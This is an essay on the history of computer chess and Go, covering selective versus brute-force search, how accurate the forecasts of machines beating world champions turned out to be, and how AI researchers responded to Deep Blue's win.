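The early advocates of selective search were right that a program could play well while examining far fewer positions, if it had enough knowledge of typical patterns. A trained policy can now beat most human players without examining any future positions. This fits Chase and Simon's account of chess masters. Adding 400 simulations greatly improves the networks' play, so they, like masters, still benefit from looking ahead to check their moves.

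But most of these researchers expected people to supply the knowledge, as rules about threats, defenses and plans. No program built that way became the strongest at chess. Berliner came closest to predicting what happened when he suggested that a program might eventually learn from experience.

He could not have followed this route on 1970s computers. If AlphaZero's training games averaged 100 plies, its 44 million games involved about 3.5 trillion simulations. At the speed of Bernstein's program, about five positions a second, those simulations would have taken more than 20,000 years, even if a network evaluation took no longer than that program's simple one. Learned selection reduces the search needed during a game, but only after an enormous amount of search during training.

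Supporters of full-width search were right that permanently discarding moves on a quick judgement was dangerous. The selective methods that succeeded, in both Stockfish and AlphaZero, let the search return to most of the moves it has neglected. Supporters were also right that fast machines would beat the hand-written chess judgement of their time. When Joe Hoane of the Deep Blue team dismissed humanlike techniques in 1996, he was right about their record up to then, but that record was a poor guide to what training would later achieve.

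Leela's victories in 2019 and 2020 refuted a stronger version of their view, that alpha-beta was inherently the best search for chess. Stockfish's later titles do not support that version, because Stockfish won them with a learned evaluation and a search that is far from full-width. The titles also do not show that hand-written selection is better than learned selection, since Stockfish and Leela run on different hardware and evaluate positions differently. Settling that question would take a match between programs with the same evaluation network and computing budget that differ only in how they choose which moves to examine.

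## How accurate were the forecasts?

Forecasts of when a computer would beat the world chess champion ranged from 1967 to never. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov under tournament conditions in February 1996 and beat him in a match in May 1997, so the earliest forecast was about 30 years too early. By the 1980s the middle of expert opinion was close to the right date, although individual experts still disagreed by decades.

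### The first forecasts and the Levy bet

Simon made the best-known forecast on November 14, 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America, later published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). He said a computer would be world champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) quotes a passage that bases the forecast on recent developments and the speed of research. Berliner had read about the chess program that Newell and Simon were writing with Shaw, and assumed the forecast rested on it. He recalls on the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he laughed, because he knew too much about chess. No program had a playing record yet, so Simon and Newell had no trend to extrapolate.

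They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. The closest match Sullivan could think of was a program's 1996 proof that settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, though a person had posed the question. If that proof counts, both achievements took nearly four times as long as predicted.

Chess players of the 1960s were more cautious, some of them far too cautious. Winter's *Chess and Computers* reproduces a report of a 1963 Moscow television discussion about chess in the year 2000. The grandmaster Yuri Averbakh expected a machine to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, which was ten years too long. The former world champion Vasily Smyslov thought a machine could no more outplay a person than a mechanical composer could rival human fantasy. The same year, Al Horowitz and P.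 L. Rothenberg wrote that people would probably keep the championship "for centuries to come" unless someone built a fantastically fast computer, which is a good description of Deep Blue.

In August 1968, a group of AI researchers began to back their forecasts with money. David Levy, then Scottish champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh, and McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy recalls in Newborn's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was earning £895 a year. Seymour Papert of MIT joined for £250 after offering to bet that a program would beat Levy within only five years. The chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki added another £250, and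 Michie later doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250.

For McCarthy's side to win, programs had to gain about 100 rating points a year. Mac Hack played at about 1500 on the United States scale, and Levy put himself at roughly 2510 in 1978. Programs gained almost nothing for the first five years. In the deciding match, in Toronto in 1978, Levy beat Chess 4.7 by 3.5–1.5. He made quiet moves whose purpose lay beyond the program's search horizon, and he lost only the game in which he deliberately tried sharp tactics.

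Levy won a second bet, which ran until 1984, by beating Cray Blitz. He lost to Deep Thought in 1989 and says he had predicted the 4–0 score. McCarthy had expected a program to beat Levy within ten years, but it took 21. He was also wrong about the method. When he paid Levy in 1978, he wrote that he had expected to win with an intelligent program and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force.

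Levy was too confident in the other direction. In about 1973 he speculated that no program would earn the International Master title before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he had changed his mind. In an Omni interview reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he was certain that a computer would become champion, and expected it to win "by sheer force of computer power".

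He forecast the method well but was much too optimistic about speed. He thought computers would almost inevitably be 100,000 to a million times faster within a decade. *'Deep Thought' in chess* (Rocks, 1989) reports that the top programs of the late 1970s examined about 4,000 positions a second and Deep Thought about 700,000, or 175 times as many. Even the 1997 Deep Blue was only about 50,000 times as fast as those late-1970s programs.

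### Forecasts from the 1980s and early 1990s

Progress looked less certain at the time than it does on a graph. In November 1981, mclure's newsgroup post *John McCarthy and computer chess* reported Ken Thompson's view that brute force might have hit "a brick wall". Thompson's Belle earned its master rating less than two years later.

At the North American computer championship in 1982, participants disagreed widely about when a program would become world champion. Monty Newborn said within five years. The chess master Mike Valvo said ten, Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote commercial chess programs, said fifteen, and Thompson said more than twenty. A few others said never. The most common forecast was by 2000 or shortly afterwards. The Spracklens were exactly right about the 1997 match, and the most common forecast was only a few years late.

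The 1984 conference panel was just as divided. Newborn again said five years, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the panelists could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

Kasparov made two forecasts that people often confuse. Hsu and colleagues recount that in January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. In a 1989 interview that Winter translates, Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him personally, because no program would surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination.

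In 1990, Kasparov told Hsu's group that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but that he and Karpov could prepare to exploit its special weaknesses. He did this against Deep Blue in 1996, but lost a year later to a version that searched only a fifth as fast as the machine he had said he could handle.

The builders of chess machines expected to win sooner than they did. According to Rocks, Berliner predicted in early 1989 that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Rocks commented that programmers' forecasts had been wildly optimistic, but that writers who said "never" had been wrong too. Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years.

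Hsu and colleagues explained their forecast in more detail than anyone else. They expected a new machine to be more than 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought, enough to search about four plies deeper at a branching factor of 6. At 200 rating points per ply, that would add 800 points and produce a rating of 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's record. With other improvements, they hoped to beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

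The machine was late, and when it played Kasparov in 1996 it had only a tenth of the intended speed. The formula also seems to have overstated how much speed raises a rating. At Deep Blue's actual speeds it gives ratings of roughly 3150 in 1996 and 3220 in 1997, which imply scores against Kasparov of 4.8 and 5.2 out of 6, but Deep Blue scored 2 and 3.5. Twelve games is a small sample, but both results fell well short even though the evaluation function had also improved. The forecast was therefore fairly lucky to be off by only five years. The machine had reached only a fifth of the planned speed by 1997, but the original plan had allowed for a margin of 500 points.

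Two Canadian researchers reached different conclusions at a conference panel published as Levinson, Hsu and colleagues' *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991). One of them, Tony Marsland, based his forecasts on expected advances in hardware. He thought it reasonable to assume that the world champion would lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a 12-game match within 25. The champion lost a game five years before the first deadline and a match, though a shorter one, 19 years before the second, but the deadlines were so loose that Marsland was unlikely to be wrong.

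Jonathan Schaeffer expected that conventional methods would not be enough to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He argued that it was still easy to set up positions that a computer completely misunderstood, and that making the computer 1,000 times as fast would not help. Deep Blue won such a match six years later, at about 270 times Deep Thought's speed. Schaeffer may well have been right about the positions, since a machine can win a match without understanding every possible position. He also thought that programs needed better ways to add chess knowledge, and the Deep Blue team made knowledge its priority after losing in 1996.

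### A trend line and a survey

The best test of forecasting methods comes from two sets of forecasts of the same event, made three years apart. Levy published *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* in 1986 (Levy, 1986). That year, he plotted program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend, which would reach the world champion's level in 1994. In 1989, at the world computer championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion.

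Levy and Newborn printed both results in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), a newsgroup discussion between programmers and players, summarizes them. The mean answer was 2005, excluding anyone who said never, and the median appeared to be about 2000. Among the named participants, Hsu said 1994, the chess master Larry Kaufman 1995, Hyatt 2000 and Levy 2014. David Cahlander, a computer scientist, said never.

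The trend was three years early and the median survey answer three years late, measured against the 1997 match. Levy made his projection 11 years before the match and the survey took place eight years before it, so the trend did somewhat better given its longer lead time. The trend was also much more accurate than the mean answer, but a mean is a poor summary of answers like these. A few people who say 2050 can raise it by years, while nobody can answer with a date in the past. The mean also leaves out people who said never, whereas a median can include them at the late end.

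Levy's own answer shows how far expert judgement could depart from a trend. He had drawn the line that reached 1994, but three years later he chose a date 20 years after 1994. The summary gives no reason. He lost 4–0 to Deep Thought seven months after the championship.

When the newsgroup took up the question in March 1993, Hyatt moved his estimate from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020 and explained why. For a couple of years he had been trying to get Cray Blitz to judge isolated passed pawns, which have no friendly pawns beside them and no enemy pawns able to stop them. Such a pawn may win the game, or it may tie down the pieces that have to defend it. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search far enough to find out. In a tournament two weeks earlier, the program created such a pawn in a solid position, got tied up defending it and was lucky to draw.

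He concluded that searches were already deep enough and that a lack of chess knowledge was holding programs back. He doubted that Deep Blue would reach 14 plies, and thought it would not beat Kasparov using general rules of this kind unless its tactics were overwhelming. Deep Blue's defeat in 1996 fits that diagnosis. But the team needed only about a year to add enough knowledge to win, whereas Hyatt had allowed two decades.

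His mistake resembles Schaeffer's and also Berliner's in the 1970s. Each had found a real weakness that more speed would not remove, and assumed that programmers had to fix it before a program could reach the top. To estimate its effect on results, they needed to know how often positions that exposed the weakness arose and how many points programs lost in them. Ratings already reflected those losses, because they are calculated from the results of whole games, and ratings were still rising.

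This table lists the main forecasts by calendar year. "Early" means the forecast date came before the event. For forecasts such as "within ten years", the forecast date is the deadline.

| Made | Forecast | Basis | Error: game, 1996 | Error: match, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: champion "within ten years" | Speed of AI research | 29 years early | 30 years early |
| 1968 | McCarthy: a program beats Levy within ten years | Judgement | Not about the champion; 11 years early for Levy's loss in 1989 | – |
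| About 1973 | Levy: electronic champion belongs in science fiction | Judgement | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1979 | Levy: champion "in due course" | Faster computers | Right, no date | Right, no date |
| 1982 | Most common view at a tournament: 2000 or soon after | Judgement | About 4 years late | About 3 years late |
| 1984 | Newborn: five years | Judgement | 7 years early | 8 years early |
| 1984 | Scherzer and Hyatt: about the end of the century | Judgement | 4 years late | 3 years late |
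| 1986 | Levy: 1994 | Ratings, 1967–1985 | 2 years early | 3 years early |
| 1988 | Kasparov: "No way" a grandmaster loses before 2000 | Judgement | Not about the champion; wrong in ten months | – |
| 1989 | Kasparov: "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" | Human intuition and imagination | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1989 | Berliner: stronger than Kasparov within three years | Deep Thought's successor | 4 years early | 5 years early |
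| 1989 | Survey median: about 2000 | Judgement of 43 people | 4 years late | 3 years late |
| 1989 | Survey mean: 2005 | The same, without "never" | 9 years late | 8 years late |
| 1989 | Levy: 2014 | Judgement | 18 years late | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues: "perhaps as soon as 1992" | Planned speed and points per ply | 4 years early | 5 years early |
| 1991 | Marsland: informal game within 10 years, 12-game match within 25 | Hardware trends | Right | Right, for a six-game match |
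| 1991 | Schaeffer: methods inadequate "for a long time to come" | Positions programs misjudged | – | Happened in 6 years |
| 1993 | Hyatt: 2010 to 2020 | Positions programs misjudged | 14 to 24 years late | 13 to 23 years late |

The list is not a fair sample, because people repeat forecasts that turned out to be embarrassing. That is probably why Kasparov's are so well known. The 1989 survey avoids much of this problem because its averages include the dull answers along with the memorable ones.

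After Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) returned to the subject in *Crystal Balls*, reviewing two decades of predictions to see who had been almost right and by what margin. Levy also compared the predictions with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and the other from rating points gained per year.

### Did trends really beat judgement?

Levy's success with a trend line depended on when he drew it. In *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984), he gave the best programs' ratings as just above 1600 in 1974, about 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in September 1983. Together with Mac Hack's roughly 1500 in 1967 and Deep Thought's 2552 in 1990, these figures allow a simple test. If Kasparov's level was 2900, as the Deep Thought team's figures imply, straight lines between pairs of ratings reach it in these years:

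| Ratings used | Points gained per year | Year the line reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 and 1974 | About 15 | After 2050 |
| 1967 and 1983 | 43 | 2000 |
| 1974 and 1983 | 66 | 1994 |
| 1983 and 1990 | 51 | 1997 |

A forecaster in 1974 who extrapolated the playing strength of chess programs would have been wrong by more than 50 years about when they would reach the world champion's level. A line fitted only to the flat years from 1968 to 1973 would never have reached that level. Simon and Newell's guess was closer than either extrapolation, with an error of 30 years.

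The other three lines give dates within three years of the match, which makes extrapolation look reliable for anyone who tried it in the 1980s. The last row gives the exact year only by luck, because Deep Thought's results after August 1988 corresponded to a rating above 2600, and using 2600 instead of 2552 moves the date to about 1995. Levy's forecast of 1994 also agrees with the line that leaves out the flat years, although he plotted ratings from 1967 onward. A straight line across the whole period gives a date closer to 2000, so he must have used somewhat different ratings or given the recent gains more weight.

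The early ratings were uncertain too. In his 1984 article, Levy put Chess 4.7 at about 1850 when he played it in 1978. If his own rating was about 2510, he should have scored 98 percent. He scored 70 percent over five games, which corresponds to a gap of about 150 points. Five games is a small sample, and he says he took unnecessary risks, but the program's official rating passed 2000 the next year, so 1850 was probably too low.

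Judgement also did better than a comparison with Levy or Hyatt suggests. The most common answer in 1982, the later of the two dates given in 1984 and the median in 1989 were all about 2000. The 1982 group's estimate, made 15 years before the match, was within a few years of it and at least as good as the projection Levy made four years later. The large errors came from individuals, and a forecaster who took the middle of each group's estimates would have done about as well as one who extended the ratings.

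The evidence favors both trends and group medians over individual experts, but it doesn't show which of the two is more accurate. They may not be independent, since most people at a computer championship knew how ratings had been rising. Chess also provides only one event to score them on, so a few years' delay in IBM's project could have made the survey look better than the trend.

### Game, match or rating

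The participants disagreed partly about what the question meant. When the newsgroup discussed the survey, Don Wedding asked whether "defeat" meant one game or a match. He predicted 1996 for a game, which was right, and 2020 for a match, which was 23 years late. Roy Eassa predicted 1993 for a game and 2003 for a match. Paul Rubin accepted 1996 for a game but said a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to play a machine that had already won a game and was getting stronger. Kasparov agreed to a rematch within a year or so. Another participant, Abhay Thorat, had guessed that a champion would agree to play for a lot of money.

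Hyatt's answer to this question, which Phelps and Whitley include, explains why the two dates could be so far apart. He said that the people he remembered discussing it had meant a title match. He would have expected any of several existing machines to win at least one game in 20 against Kasparov, who was no more than 200 to 300 rating points better. A player rated 250 points lower should score nearly four points in 20 games. The date of the first win therefore depended partly on how many games the champion chose to play against machines, and between 1989 and 1996 he played very few at tournament speed.

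Whether a forecast was right also depends on the speed of play. In August 1994 the program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a tournament in London by 1.5–0.5, in games with 25 minutes for each player. If that result counts, Levy's trend line was exactly right. Steven Edwards, another participant in the newsgroup, had bet that by the end of 1995 a program would beat the champion in a match or reach his rating. He did not mention a time limit for the games when he described the bet, so he and his opponent could both have claimed to win.

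Winning a six-game match is also weaker evidence than having a higher rating. Levy concluded in 1997 only that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The two ratings come from separate groups of players, so computers could have overtaken humans some years earlier or later.

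Jay Whitley, who posted the survey summary, thought Levy's question was about when a computer would be rated higher than the champion. If he was correct and 2006 is the right date, the ranking of the forecasts changes. Levy's trend would be 12 years early, the survey's median six years early, and its mean only one year early. Hyatt's revised estimate would be four to 14 years late instead of 13 to 23.

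No computer ever became the official world chess champion, because the international federation did not let machines compete for the title. Simon and Newell had worded their forecast to allow for this.

### Go

Most forecasts about Go were too pessimistic, the opposite of Simon and Newell's error. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board, and a position typically offers about 250 legal moves. Nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for these positions either, so the methods that worked in chess did badly. In 1984 Levy forecast that by 1994 a chess program would have won a tournament game against a grandmaster, but no Go program would play above beginner level. The chess forecast came true in 1988, and the Go forecast was at least roughly right. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing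 Go program in a few months.

Hut added that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. He was right about the programs of 1997, but current programs are little help in predicting how long a new method will take to appear.

In 2006, Rémi Coulom and other programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judged a position by playing it out many times with partly random moves, so it did not need a hand-written evaluation function. Go programs then improved quickly. In March 2014, Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, meaning the program started with four stones on the board. Coulom told Wired magazine that winning without a handicap might take another ten years, though he said he did not like to make predictions.

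Coulom had forecast ten years, but it took about a year and a half for a program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1. If Coulom's forecast was about a player of Lee's strength, it was about eight years too long. He knew as much about the problem as anyone, since he had helped to invent the search method that AlphaGo used.

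AlphaGo guided that search with separate policy and value networks, which AlphaZero later combined into one. The policy network learned first from about 30 million positions in human games and then from self-play. The version that played Fan Hui also ran on far more hardware than earlier programs, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. But hardware does not account for most of the improvement, since AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine.

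Extrapolating the trend in Go had produced at least one good forecast. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out in a 2016 essay that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs in 2011 and expected them to pass the best people in about four years, which was only about a year off. Progress then slowed, and Brundage thought that anyone who repeated the extrapolation shortly before AlphaGo would probably have predicted a later date. A forecaster in 2014 could therefore choose between trends, as Levy could in 1986, but this time the more recent trend gave a worse forecast.

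On the 1991 panel, David Wilkins, who wrote PARADISE, argued that a symbolic program would need planning and goal-directed search to succeed at Go, and that the game would encourage machine learning and visual reasoning (Levinson and colleagues). AlphaGo relied heavily on learning, and it used a type of neural network that researchers had developed to recognize images. But it was not a symbolic program, and nobody gave it explicit goals such as capturing a group of stones. Wilkins identified some of the abilities that would matter but did not foresee how a program would get them.

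Changes of method explain much of the difference between the two games' trends. In chess, the flat years ended around the time Slate and Atkin switched to full-width search, and the leading machines kept the same basic design until 1997 while their hardware got steadily faster. Levy drew his trend line in the middle of that period. Go programs changed their basic method twice in ten years. But a new method does not always break a trend. The chess ratings that AI Impacts examined kept rising steadily while programs adopted null-move pruning and late-move reductions. Those methods gradually improved an existing kind of search, whereas AlphaGo's networks supplied the judgement of moves and positions that Go programmers had never managed to write by hand.

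## How did AI researchers respond when the less humanlike method won?

Deep Blue's victory gave AI researchers a champion, but many had hoped that building a strong chess player would also show them how intelligent thought works. By the late 1980s, some were already complaining that programs kept getting stronger while researchers learned little from them. They often made the point by comparing chess with the fruit fly used in genetics research.

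### The fruit fly of AI

Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, apparently to defend himself against physicists who resented the computer time he spent on it. He worked at ITEP, the Moscow institute whose program beat the American one in 1967. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, dates the remark to 1965 and traces its first appearance in print to Simon in 1973. Geneticists study Drosophila, the fruit fly, because it is convenient. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), McCarthy, who credited Kronrod with the comparison, imagines a critic telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 to work on elephants because they are far more useful. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks, that thousands fit in a bottle and that they are cheap to feed.

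Simon expected more from chess than geneticists expect from fruit flies. Ensmenger quotes Simon's view that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Geneticists do not expect to explain heredity just by breeding an impressive fly. They design experiments to answer questions about heredity. Chase and Simon used chess in this way when they tested masters' memory. Tournament programs were not designed to answer a question of this kind, so their scientific value depended on whether their methods were useful elsewhere.

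A month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared computer chess to a genetics that had concentrated since 1910 on breeding flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He named three human techniques that chess programs of the time lacked. People select promising moves. They also reject a move by analogy with a similar one that failed. An early Soviet program did this too, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. Finally, people divide the board into regions, analyze each one somewhat separately and then consider how the regions interact. McCarthy thought that on a board of 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as on a normal board, but existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

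McCarthy had already found a case where programs got the right answer without the ability it was thought to require. In a position from Berliner's thesis, White wins by walking the king around a blocked chain of pawns and capturing one of them, which takes up to ten moves. Berliner had argued in 1974 that a program searching five plies would just move its king toward the center, and that it needed a global strategy. In 1989, McCarthy asked participants at the world computer championship to try the position on their programs. All the programs solved it by brute force, in 3 to 20 seconds. Hardly anything except the kings could move, so the same few positions kept recurring, and transposition tables let the programs skip most of the search.

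A person solves this problem by noticing that Black's king must stay on one of eight squares to stop a white pawn from becoming a queen. Black's exact moves therefore don't matter, and White can plan its king's walk as a single step. If White's king started farther away and needed 14 moves, a person would find the problem no harder, but a program would have to search eight plies deeper to find the capture. McCarthy wanted a mathematical theory of this kind of reasoning, and the programs' success did not provide one.

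*Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989) considered it plausible that brute force, using known techniques and faster hardware, would beat the world champion within ten years. It also predicted that search would become thousands or even millions of times more efficient, because people played so well while examining so few positions. Both expectations held up. By Hippke's figures, Stockfish 8 reached about Kasparov's level with a search smaller than Deep Blue's by a factor in that range.

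Human players had proved that a much smaller search could be enough, but not how programs would manage with one. Programs did return to selecting moves, using null moves and reductions. McCarthy overestimated the importance of dividing the board into regions, which he called absolutely necessary for Go. AlphaGo's programmers never wrote a routine for it, although its networks may have learned something similar.

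### Did tournaments hold back research?

Ensmenger blames the problem largely on tournaments. Full-width minimax search was easy to program, tolerated mistakes and improved with every new computer. Peter Jennings's Microchess, written in 1976, fitted into 1,024 bytes. Chess also had ratings, a standard notation and many recorded games, so programmers could measure their progress and show it to the public. That was valuable in the 1970s, when a highly critical British review, the Lighthill report, led to cuts in AI funding. Programmers therefore worked on whatever would win the next tournament. Ensmenger compares this with early genetics, where researchers used the fruit fly, which suited the study of inheritance, and neglected embryology. He concludes that computer chess drew attention away from more general work and produced few theoretical insights.

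Jonathan Schaeffer had made a similar complaint on the 1991 conference panel, although he wrote competitive chess programs himself. In the record by Levinson and colleagues, he says that computer chess had stopped being a testbed for AI and become a separate subject, most of it "engineering, not science". Because faster programs won more games, he argued, programmers would rather make a move generator 10 percent faster than spend years on a program that learned. He said that after three decades nobody understood how errors in search and errors in knowledge affected each other, and nobody was building tools for adding chess knowledge. Schaeffer granted that chess had demonstrated the power of brute force, produced iterative deepening and shown that the usual AI languages were too slow for competitive play, but he was not sure that these results justified the effort.

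David Wilkins and Tony Marsland defended chess research on the same panel. Wilkins said that search methods, endgame databases and work on chunking had spread from chess to other areas of AI. He also valued chess for its clear measure of success, whereas in research on language understanding, he said, it could be hard to tell whether the latest thesis was an improvement. Marsland described 20 years of computer championships as a series of experiments that had identified which methods worked, and suggested testing theorem provers and translation programs in the same way. Competitive testing on shared problems has since become routine in AI, which supports this part of the defense.

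But even Wilkins thought that faster hardware had made chess less useful for research. He preferred Go, or a contest in which programs received the rules of an unfamiliar game at the start of the match, so that nobody could tune them beforehand. In the preface to a book on computer chess, Ken Thompson (1990), who had helped build Belle, mentioned the hope that Go would become the Drosophila of AI "where chess has failed".

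Ensmenger's argument explains well why computer chess became narrow, but it is less convincing about AI as a whole. Wilkins remarked that chess had received little funding. McCarthy recalls that in the 1970s he persuaded a manager at DARPA, the American defense research agency, that a student's chess program was useful research on recognizing patterns. The manager asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. If chess embarrassed funders, it probably did not take much money from other research. The funders' attitude may even have made programmers more dependent on tournaments and publicity.

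Tournaments also don't fully explain why humanlike programs failed. CAPS-II and Pioneer did not play full games well, and once programmers found safer ways to discard moves, competition favored those methods. Bernstein's selective program used minimax, which counts against Ensmenger's claim that minimax shut out selective methods. The winners of the 1970s had abandoned selecting moves by quick judgement, and they had good reason to.

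Ensmenger also wrote that computer chess had no "second act" comparable to the fruit fly's later use in population genetics. Six years later, AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go. It came close to what Wilkins had asked for, though it trained separately on each game for hours or days before playing a match.

### What had Deep Blue shown?

AI researchers were slow to accept that speed could make up for missing knowledge. Marsland noted in 1991 that many still resisted the idea more than a decade after Belle's playoff victory. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later made this reluctance part of a general argument about AI. After Deep Blue won, researchers disagreed about whether speed was the reason.

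*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997) contains two opposing explanations of the machine's win. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had expected Kasparov to win easily, credited its "brute calculating ability". Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata gave more credit to the chess knowledge built into it. They calculated that doubling the machine's speed between the matches had added only a fraction of a ply to its search depth, yet grandmasters saw a clear change in its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata pointed to its opening book, its evaluation function and its ability to adjust the value of a piece to suit the position, so that a bishop could be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

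Simon and Munakata were answering a different question from Seirawan. They had a good case that knowledge explained most of the machine's improvement since 1996. Seirawan was comparing the machine with a person, and the obvious difference was its enormous search. The 1996 version, with less chess knowledge, had already won a game against Kasparov. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, credited its evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games as well as its search.

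IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use AI, Korf (1997) reports in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*. Korf thought IBM was equating AI with imitating human thought. He replied that alpha-beta search with an evaluation function was among the oldest AI techniques, and that the field looked unsuccessful partly because people stopped calling its successes AI. In *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, written the day after the match, Taylor (1997) called IBM's answer ridiculous and asked that nobody take the victory away from AI researchers now that they had finally won.

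Robert Levinson, who had chaired the 1991 panel, accepted that Deep Blue had some intelligence but rated it low. According to a UC Santa Cruz news release, he and his student Jeff Wilkinson wrote a paper, "Deep Blue is still an infant", calling for a program that could manage its own computing resources, assess its errors, generalize from experience and improve without its designers. Deep Blue could do very little of this, since its team had to correct its weaknesses between games.

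### Did critics move the goalposts?

Some people suspected that critics dropped chess as a test of intelligence because a machine had passed it. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* jokes that humanity's "spin-doctors" had already prepared a face-saving interpretation of the match. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did change his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in a 1996 newspaper interview that Ensmenger quotes. He now believed that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

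In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter treated thinking as one way of producing the result, like flapping, while McDermott treated it as the result itself, like flying.

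To decide whether someone changed their standard after Deep Blue won, we need to know what it was before the match. According to Ensmenger, Newell, Shaw and Simon insisted in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, as part of a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought. Anyone who had held that view could consistently deny in 1997 that Deep Blue explained human thinking. Shannon had written in 1950 that a solution to computer chess would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking was possible or to restrict their concept of thinking.

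Hofstadter had inferred from human experience that playing chess well required thought, and he was right to abandon that inference. Strong play is good evidence that a person recognizes patterns and selects moves, because a person cannot examine millions of positions. Deep Blue could, so its strong play was much weaker evidence of those abilities. Its victory was still a major success on a problem AI researchers had set themselves.

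Other critics argued, less convincingly, that Deep Blue could not be intelligent because it searched "blindly". McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 familiar ones. The player would be unaware of the comparisons and experience the result as insight, but a program that made the same comparisons would look as blind as Deep Blue. By the critics' reasoning, no machine could count as intelligent once people understood how it worked.

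McDermott thought Deep Blue was only a "little bit" intelligent because it was so narrow. It could not recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He also admitted telling his students after the 1996 match that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.

### Learning before it worked

Simon and Munakata expected the next advances to come from learning. They argued that people could not write and keep updating all the patterns a program would need, so the program should learn them from published games and its own analyses. Shortly before the 1997 match, DeCoste doubted in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that brute force would be enough to beat Kasparov, and called machine learning perhaps the best hope for significant near-term progress.

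Feng-hsiung Hsu had reached a more limited version of this view by 1991, from his experience with Deep Thought. He told the panel that capable chess experts had revised the machine's evaluation function several times without much improvement, and occasionally made it worse, because they brought their prejudices as well as their expertise. Hsu proposed that people should tell the program only which features mattered, such as isolated pawns. Statistics from high-quality games, with some further help from experts, would then determine how much each feature counted and even the form of the function.

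Levinson's program Morph had to find the features too. It looked only one ply ahead, scoring the position after each legal move and choosing the move that seemed to leave its opponent worst off. The scores came from stored patterns. Some described which pieces attacked or defended which others, and some described the balance of material, such as being two pawns up and a rook down. Each pattern had a weight between 0 and 1 that estimated how good such positions were. After every game, Morph used the result to adjust the weights and to create, delete or generalize patterns. Levinson did not tell it that having more pieces was an advantage or what each piece was worth.

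Morph learned to beat human novices but came nowhere near the search programs:

| Program | Supplied by people | Set by training | Search during play | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1990 | Search and features | Weights of about 120 features | 750,000 positions a second | Grandmaster level |
| Morph, 1991 | A way to describe patterns | Patterns and their weights | One ply | Beat novices |
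| AlphaZero, 2017 | Rules, search and network design | Policy and value | 80,000 positions a second | Beat Stockfish |

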